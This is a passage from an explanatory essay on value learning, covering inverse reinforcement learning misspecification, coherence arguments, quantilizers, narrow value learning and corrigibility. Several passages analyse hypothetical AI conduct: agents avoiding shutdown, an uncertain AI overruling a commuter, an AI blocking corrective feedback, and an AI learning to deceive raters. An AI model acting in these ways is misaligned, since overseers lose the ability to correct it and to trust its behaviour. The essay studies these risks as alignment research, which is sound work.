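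None of the standard models can guarantee that the program will identify the best policies correctly if it has the wrong discount rate (how much less the person values a reward for each step of delay) or is wrong about how actions change the world. The 2023 paper treated reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones. A sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. If the program is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions change the world, the difference between the learned reward function and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

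A tiny error can matter a lot. Suppose our commuter values tomorrow's points at 0.90 of today's, but the program assumes 0.91. The program could add a loan to its inferred reward function that gives 91 points for taking the bus and subtracts 100 points the next day. At the assumed rate, the loan is worth 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0, so adding it doesn't change the predicted behaviour. At the commuter's real rate, it is worth 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1 point in favour of the bus. A loan a thousand times larger would fit the behaviour just as well and be worth 1,000 points, enough to outweigh everything else the commuter cares about. If the error in the rate were smaller, a larger loan would have the same effect.

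These are worst cases, and they are unlikely to match anyone's actual values. The sequel suggests that limiting the set of possible reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the set still includes the true one. Misspecified models can also be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. But people choose routes often, and a bad recommendation usually delays them by a few minutes. A system that maximises a utility function for everything is much more likely to find the cases where the function is badly wrong.

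### Fitting the model to biased people

Experiments on biased behaviour suggest how much a wrong model can hurt inference in less extreme cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a program with a correct model of a person's bias to one that treats the bias as noise. The second can do so badly that it would be better to keep its initial guess about the rewards. With the right model, however, a bias can make someone's preferences easier to infer. Suppose there is a hole near two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like more.

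We rarely know people's exact biases, but we can more easily measure how reliably they choose well. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports, from simulations and a study with real people, that estimating this reliability separately for each type of feedback improves reward learning, even when people have systematic biases. Overestimating people's rationality can badly harm reward learning. These results are consistent with the finding that treating bias as noise can be disastrous, because a well-measured noise level can be better than a default one and still much worse than knowing the bias.

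More recent work tries to be more specific about where people go wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on evidence that people plan using a simplified picture of a task, which is affected by what they pay attention to. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Earlier methods assumed people were less rational throughout a scenario that tends to provoke a bias, so they also discounted the people who had avoided it. The paper argues for looking at the particular response instead.

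### Would better prediction be enough?

An AI model that predicted human choices perfectly would not answer Christiano's question, because his easy goal inference problem starts with perfect predictions.

In a small example from the 2019 experiments, choosing the method with the best predictions would have given almost useless rewards. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the grids and tested how well each method predicted an optimal person's moves. The learning method without the near-optimal start predicted best, at 72.4% correct, although its inferred rewards yielded only 2.6% of the possible total. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the moves, but its rewards yielded 98.1%. This mismatch arises partly because several moves are often equally good, so a method can find the right rewards without predicting which move the person will take.

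Testing predictions in new circumstances helps. If our commuter takes the bus on wet mornings, they may like buses in the rain or dislike getting soaked. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but they can predict different choices once the city builds a covered cycle path. Rawat and Rust explain that reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well can give different predictions when the environment changes. To address misspecification, Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many possible situations, although he admits it is unclear how to train a model on situations nobody observes.

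An accurate AI model of people could provide those missing situations, although the impossibility theorem would still apply. It could be more useful for predicting what the commuter would choose after seeing the rain radar or thinking for a week. If we assume that people choose better when they know more, a choice they would change is probably a mistake. That assumption is sensible but normative, and somebody would have to decide whether the commuter changed their choice because they were informed or merely persuaded.

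### Settling for a good enough function

Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists ways to look for a utility function that is safe to maximise even if it isn't exactly the true one. One is to study how the brain plans. A commenter suggested starting with the psychology of what values are and how the brain represents them. A utility function may describe someone's choices at one moment, but it doesn't explain how they revise their values when their understanding of the world changes. This research could replace guesses about human mistakes with evidence. It might show that our commuter drinks tea in the evening out of habit, but we would still have to decide whether the habit is a mistake.

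People also say what they want, and Shah was optimistic about assuming that speech and action mostly agree, with rules for cases where they conflict, though he knew of no work that resolved such conflicts in practice. If our commuter says they want to cycle more but keeps taking the bus, the program has to decide whether the statement was wishful or taking the bus was a lapse. Speech is also behaviour, so the impossibility theorem applies to it too. But assuming that people are usually honest about their wishes would rule out many absurd explanations, including the one in which the commuter hates everything they choose.

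Armstrong's research programme aims for an adequate utility function rather than a perfect one. He wants to build it from partial preferences, which are the limited comparisons people make between situations they imagine. The commuter might compare arriving dry with arriving wet without having any view about most possible lives. The programme would then combine these comparisons and settle the conflicts between them. This is more realistic than expecting to find a complete utility function already in someone's head. However, different ways of settling the conflicts would produce different functions, so the result depends on rules the designers choose.

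Another option is to accept an imperfect utility function but stop short of maximising it. A quantilizer takes a distribution of actions, such as those people ordinarily take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top *N*%. Suppose one action in 10,000 would be a disaster, but a faulty utility function scores it highest. A maximiser would always choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would choose it with a probability of 1 in 100, because keeping 1% of the distribution makes each remaining action at most a hundred times as likely.

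This protection depends on starting with a distribution in which disasters are rare, and it weakens as the quantilizer picks from a smaller top fraction to get better results. If it picks from only the top 0.01%, it chooses the disaster every time. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. A hundred independent choices, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, give about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Picking from a larger fraction would reduce the risk but keep the system closer to ordinary human performance. Shah thought that if safe methods couldn't exceed human performance, economic incentives would probably lead people to use unsafe methods that could.

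## Why did the sequence turn to narrow value learning, and what followed?

None of these repairs looked easy to Shah. In the second part of the sequence, he returned to the assumption he had made "by fiat" and asked why a superintelligent AI would need a correct utility function at all.

The usual argument is that we shouldn't be able to exploit an AI that is much more intelligent than we are, because it could find and fix any weakness that we could find. An agent that nobody can exploit must look to us as if it maximises expected utility. Maximising even a slightly wrong utility function can be catastrophic, and human values are so complex that we would probably get the function at least slightly wrong. If this is right, mathematics determines everything about a superintelligent AI except its utility function, so we can make the AI safe only by getting that function right.

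The step from being unexploitable to maximising utility relies on coherence arguments, which show that some patterns of choice guarantee a loss. Suppose our commuter prefers cycling to the bus, the bus to the train, and the train to cycling, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Someone could sell them the train in place of the bicycle, then the bus, then the bicycle again. The commuter would have paid three pence to end up where they started. Ranking the options consistently prevents this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem extends the idea to gambles. It shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function.

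### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah replies in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible agent passes this test. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the AI does what the policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An AI that follows the policy earns the point at every step, so it maximises this function. This construction is almost the same as the one behind *R*<sub>π</sub>, the reward for doing whatever the commuter already does.

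A commenter pointed out that an AI whose policy is to switch itself off at noon could earn more points by disobeying once and then collecting points all afternoon, so the function has to give 0 forever after the first departure from the policy. Shah agreed and explained that he had been assuming the world never ends.

A robot that twitches at random also maximises a function of this kind. So does the commuter who pays three pence to swap tickets and ends up with the original one, if they value the swapping. Knowing that an AI maximises expected utility therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. Coherence would rule out more if utility depended only on the state of the world at a single moment. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility would, and such a function would leave out things people care about, such as having taken the bus three days running.

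In Shah's example, knowing how a calculator works gives much better predictions than describing it as a maximiser whose goal is to give correct answers. The maximiser description would predict that the calculator answers 8 to 5 + 3, but it would predict the same answer after someone had hit the calculator with a hammer. If we counted building armour among the calculator's possible actions, the description would also predict that it builds some.

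Not every small error in a utility function is dangerous. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and someone mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. At worst, this error leads to Shah stubbing his toe. Small errors are catastrophic when they concern a broad goal that the AI pursues everywhere, so the worry is about goal-directed systems, Shah's informal term for systems that are trying to achieve something.

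He held that we can learn nothing useful about future AI from coherence arguments alone, "with almost the force of a theorem". But he still thought an AI that worked by maximising a simple, explicit utility function would be dangerous. He also thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, which would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. However, if AI has goals because people choose to build it that way, they could choose to build something else.

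### Does training supply the goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had popularised coherence arguments among AI safety researchers, made the best objection in the comments. He replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning nearly always scores an AI on later outcomes, so training penalises strategies that go round in circles. Natural selection does the same to animals that waste energy. An AI could in theory place infinite value on going round in circles, but training would remove that preference.

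This is a better reason to expect goal-directed AI than the theorem is. But as another commenter pointed out, it adds a premise. The full argument needs to show that the AI cares about outcomes, and then that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes is dangerous. Coherence helps only with the second step. The commenter imagined a class of teenagers trading on a pretend stock market who don't care how much fake money they end up with, but love making the prices show funny numbers. They could pass up easy profits indefinitely. Someone replied that they would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who did care. That reply is also a claim about which agents survive in a particular environment, rather than about what any intelligent agent must want.

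Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the middle position that coherence puts pressure on the preferences an agent actually has. A commuter who wants to keep their money has a reason to stop paying for circular swaps. The twitching robot wants nothing, so coherence puts no pressure on it.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, filled the gap with an assumption about rewards. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can reach nine final states if it stays on but only one if it switches off. If we draw the reward for each state independently from the same distribution, there is a 90% chance that the best state is one of the nine, so most such agents would stay on. Turner acknowledged that designers don't draw rewards at random, but he thought the result still revealed a lot about the pressures on an agent.

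When Shah wrote the sequence, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning would lead to AI with general, human-level abilities. In a later comment he thought this was more likely, which made him think powerful AI was also more likely to be goal-directed. He still didn't think planning required the dangerous kind of goals, since Google Maps plans routes but people do the driving. His critic replied that Google Maps uses a model of the world that people gave it, while a generally intelligent planner would have to build its own. The critic added that people who blindly follow a plan they can't understand are just an extension of the AI, and that powerful goal-directed systems might be necessary to defend against badly designed ones.

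Shah's logical point still holds, but it is less reassuring in practice than it might seem, because people can design AI without dangerous goals only if such systems are useful enough to compete.

### Two meanings of narrow value learning

Once Shah gave up the single utility function, he could consider more modest kinds of value learning. He defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest method is imitation. An AI that learns from people's judgements of behaviour instead can outperform them, because people can often recognise a good performance that they couldn't give themselves.

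Most work on IRL is narrow in this sense. IRL can be better than direct copying even when the aim is only to imitate. If a person does X half the time and Y the other half, and the AI can reproduce only X, a direct copier will do X half the time and something strange the rest of the time. An IRL system can learn that X earns a decent reward and stick to X.

In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, which Shah reprinted, Christiano defines a narrow system as one that learns someone's immediate subgoals and instrumental values, the things they want as a means to something else. It might learn that they want an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It could correct what they would recognise as mistakes, but it wouldn't pursue radically different short-term goals to serve their deeper values. An ambitious system could keep pursuing their goals after their death or, if humanity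 disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want.

A commenter noticed that pure imitation fits Shah's definition of narrow value learning but perhaps not Christiano's. Shah said he had deliberately used one term for both because he thought they referred to the same thing. He argued that an imitator that worked well in a domain would have to learn people's instrumental goals there, even if it never represented them explicitly. He defined narrow learning by behaviour so that methods without an explicit account of preferences would count.

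Narrow systems can also vary greatly in scope. One might learn only what food our commuter likes, while another might work out their life goals and help achieve them over decades. A system that behaved well in every possible situation would do everything ambitious value learning is meant to do.

Christiano worried that narrow learning might not be enough, since people will eventually want AI to make plans far better than their own. But he thought it could go further than it first appears. People have clear instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, understanding what they want and staying in control of their AI systems. An AI could use its full abilities to pursue these goals, so its users wouldn't have to fall behind their competitors. It could also catch errors in people's reasoning as they work out their deeper values, or help them carry out sophisticated plans one step at a time.

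However, removing obstacles to reasoning can backfire. One commenter imagined a believer who wants to become 100% certain that God exists before thinking any further. Because they can't, they keep thinking and eventually decide that total certainty would have been a bad idea. An assistant that had helped them become certain at the start would have prevented them from reaching that conclusion.

### Staying on course

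Instrumental values change with circumstances. Our commuter values a bus pass because the bus goes to their office, and will stop valuing it if the office moves. An AI that had learned only to keep the pass topped up would continue to do so after the move. Shah argued that any system meant to produce good outcomes over the long term therefore needs continuing feedback from people, or from something known to share their values, such as a sufficiently good imitation of a person. A complete utility function is supposed to cover every future situation in advance, which is one reason he found the ambitious proposal implausible.

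An AI that maximises its current estimate of the reward has a reason to block any feedback that would change the estimate. For example, an AI trying to top up as many bus passes as possible would top up fewer if the commuter could tell it to stop. Shah's next step was to make the AI uncertain about the reward and let it account for that uncertainty when it acts.

Suppose it's raining, and the AI assigns a 70% probability that the commuter hates getting soaked and a 30% probability that they love it. It can send them by bus or bicycle, or it can ask first, which loses 1 point for annoying them.

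| | Hates rain (70%) | Loves rain (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Ask, then choose | 5 | 9 | 6.2 |

If the AI can't ask, it chooses the bus. An AI that was certain of the single reward function 0.7*R*<sub>1</sub> + 0.3*R*<sub>2</sub> would make the same choice, because averaging an action's scores under the two functions gives the same result as scoring it with the averaged function. So uncertainty that the AI can't reduce doesn't protect against maximising the wrong thing.

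If the AI can ask, it does. It still maximises one function, which scores each history by averaging the two rewards, weighted by the probabilities the AI would hold after that history. The AI now has a reason to seek information and respond to it, but this reason disappears as the AI grows confident. Asking always loses 1 point and gains 4 if the commuter loves rain, so it is worthwhile only while the probability that they love rain is above 25%.

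The same reasoning can make an AI accept being switched off. Suppose it is about to book a taxi, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that the taxi is worth 5 points to the commuter and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Booking is worth 1 point on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the commuter never makes mistakes, letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the AI should leave the decision to them. If the commuter decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, this falls to 3 − 5*e*, and the AI does better by overruling them once *e* is above 40%. If the AI were 95% confident that the taxi was a good idea, it would overrule anyone who was wrong more than 5% of the time.

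Shah thought this was fine if the AI's confidence was justified, since it would then know better than the commuter. The danger is misspecification. If the commuter wants to work from home and the AI has never considered that possibility, it can become very confident in the wrong answer. Shah concluded that reward uncertainty was not enough and that the AI also needs to be corrigible, meaning that it tries to do what people want and lets them correct it or switch it off.

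The sequence ended in February 2019 with several ways to pursue this. An AI could learn human norms and follow them while doing a task, so that an assistant told to save our commuter money wouldn't dodge the bus fare. A collection of specialised AI services could keep one another in check. People could also train overseers, as they train the operators of complicated machinery, to give feedback that leads an AI to behave well. None of these approaches removes the need for a mistake model, because any AI that learns from feedback must make assumptions about how that feedback relates to what people want. But people can notice some wrong assumptions and correct them along the way.

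### Can an AI help without knowing what matters?

A commenter doubted that narrow learning could work without knowledge of people's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake. We understand one another's immediate aims partly because we have a good idea of the terminal values behind them. An AI might learn from experience how much someone values various resources, but it is unclear how it could compare them in a new situation without knowing what they are ultimately for. If the dollar collapsed overnight, an AI that had learned only that its user valued dollars might sell everything else they owned to buy more before they woke up.

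Shah answered that the AI would have some idea of terminal values. It could predict that we don't want to die, that we probably prefer happiness to suffering, and that we would like conscious life to continue. But it couldn't turn this into a function that was safe to maximise. He expected most changes in people's priorities to be gradual, so the AI could carry on as before until it received new feedback. When it was unsure, it could keep options open, though he presented this as speculation about what narrow learners might do.

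The commenter suggested that Shah was describing a way to build corrigibility, like that of a human assistant who understands their boss's values but doesn't try to maximise them directly. Shah said this was the best description of his position so far, but it still felt slightly wrong in a way he couldn't identify.

His answer makes narrow learning more plausible but also less separate from the ambitious problem. The AI still has to infer something about deeper values, and every such inference needs normative assumptions. But a rougher estimate of those values is enough, because the AI doesn't depend entirely on the estimate being right.

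### Oversight and written guidance

Shah later joined Google DeepMind, where his work has continued to emphasise feedback. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a post he co-wrote, describes human oversight as critical to keeping AI safe and aligned with human values. It focuses on amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI systems. Amplified oversight is also a large part of Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to technical safety, for which Shah was the lead author. That approach adds monitoring and restrictions on access, in case training produces a misaligned model anyway. It doesn't require anyone to write down or infer a complete human utility function first.

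AI companies also describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, in public documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These address the specification problem, but in a very different form from the one Shah set out in 2018, because they don't assign a number to every possible history. The model has to interpret words such as "honest" and "harmful" using what it has learned about people from their writing and from feedback. This avoids having to infer everything from actions, but much of the definition then depends on how the model interprets those words.

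### The case for the ambitious aim

Some researchers still want a more principled solution. In *New year, new research agenda post* (2022), Charlie Steiner proposed to "solve value learning first", before anyone builds superintelligent AI. He described this aim as mostly parallel to ambitious value learning.

Steiner's main concern is that simplified models of people fail in important cases. If an AI assumes that humans can't be manipulated, it will take high ratings at face value, so it may learn to deceive people and conclude from their ratings that they love being deceived. To recognise manipulation, it has to understand that people would reject some of the preferences they reveal. Engineers could patch such problems one at a time, but Steiner expects that at some point solving value learning would be quicker.

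He has a similar objection to relying on language models that imitate what people write about values. Such a model doesn't separate people's values from the conclusions they happen to reach. It might not endorse the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't know to endorse them.

Steiner also argues that a good theory would make safe AI cheaper to build. Many current methods need large amounts of human feedback. If researchers knew exactly what they wanted an AI to learn about people, the AI could learn most of this from the data it already uses to learn about the world.

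He sketches how this might work with unlimited computing power. The AI would generate a huge variety of predictive models of the world, each with its own account of what a person values. It would score these models using some starting rules and a few labelled examples, then combine the best ones to evaluate plans. It would then revise the rules to fit the person's preferences about how others should model them, and run the process again. For example, a smoker's behaviour may suggest that they want cigarettes, but they may want others to see this as an addiction rather than one of their values.

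This approach addresses the impossibility result directly by letting people's own views help decide which of their desires count as mistakes. But somebody still has to choose the starting rules and decide which statements or actions reveal a preference about being modelled. A smoker, for example, may call the habit an addiction one day and a pleasure another. Steiner lists such gaps as "miracles" that the plan requires, and says that researchers couldn't yet design a satisfactory value learner even with infinite computing power. He was still optimistic, because an engineer who finds that a question has no answer can ask for something more feasible.

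He didn't claim that the more practical methods were bound to fail. He gave a 50% chance that superintelligent AI would arrive between 2031 and 2049, which he thought left time for basic research. If it were coming very soon, he would instead try to put humans in control and hope for the best.
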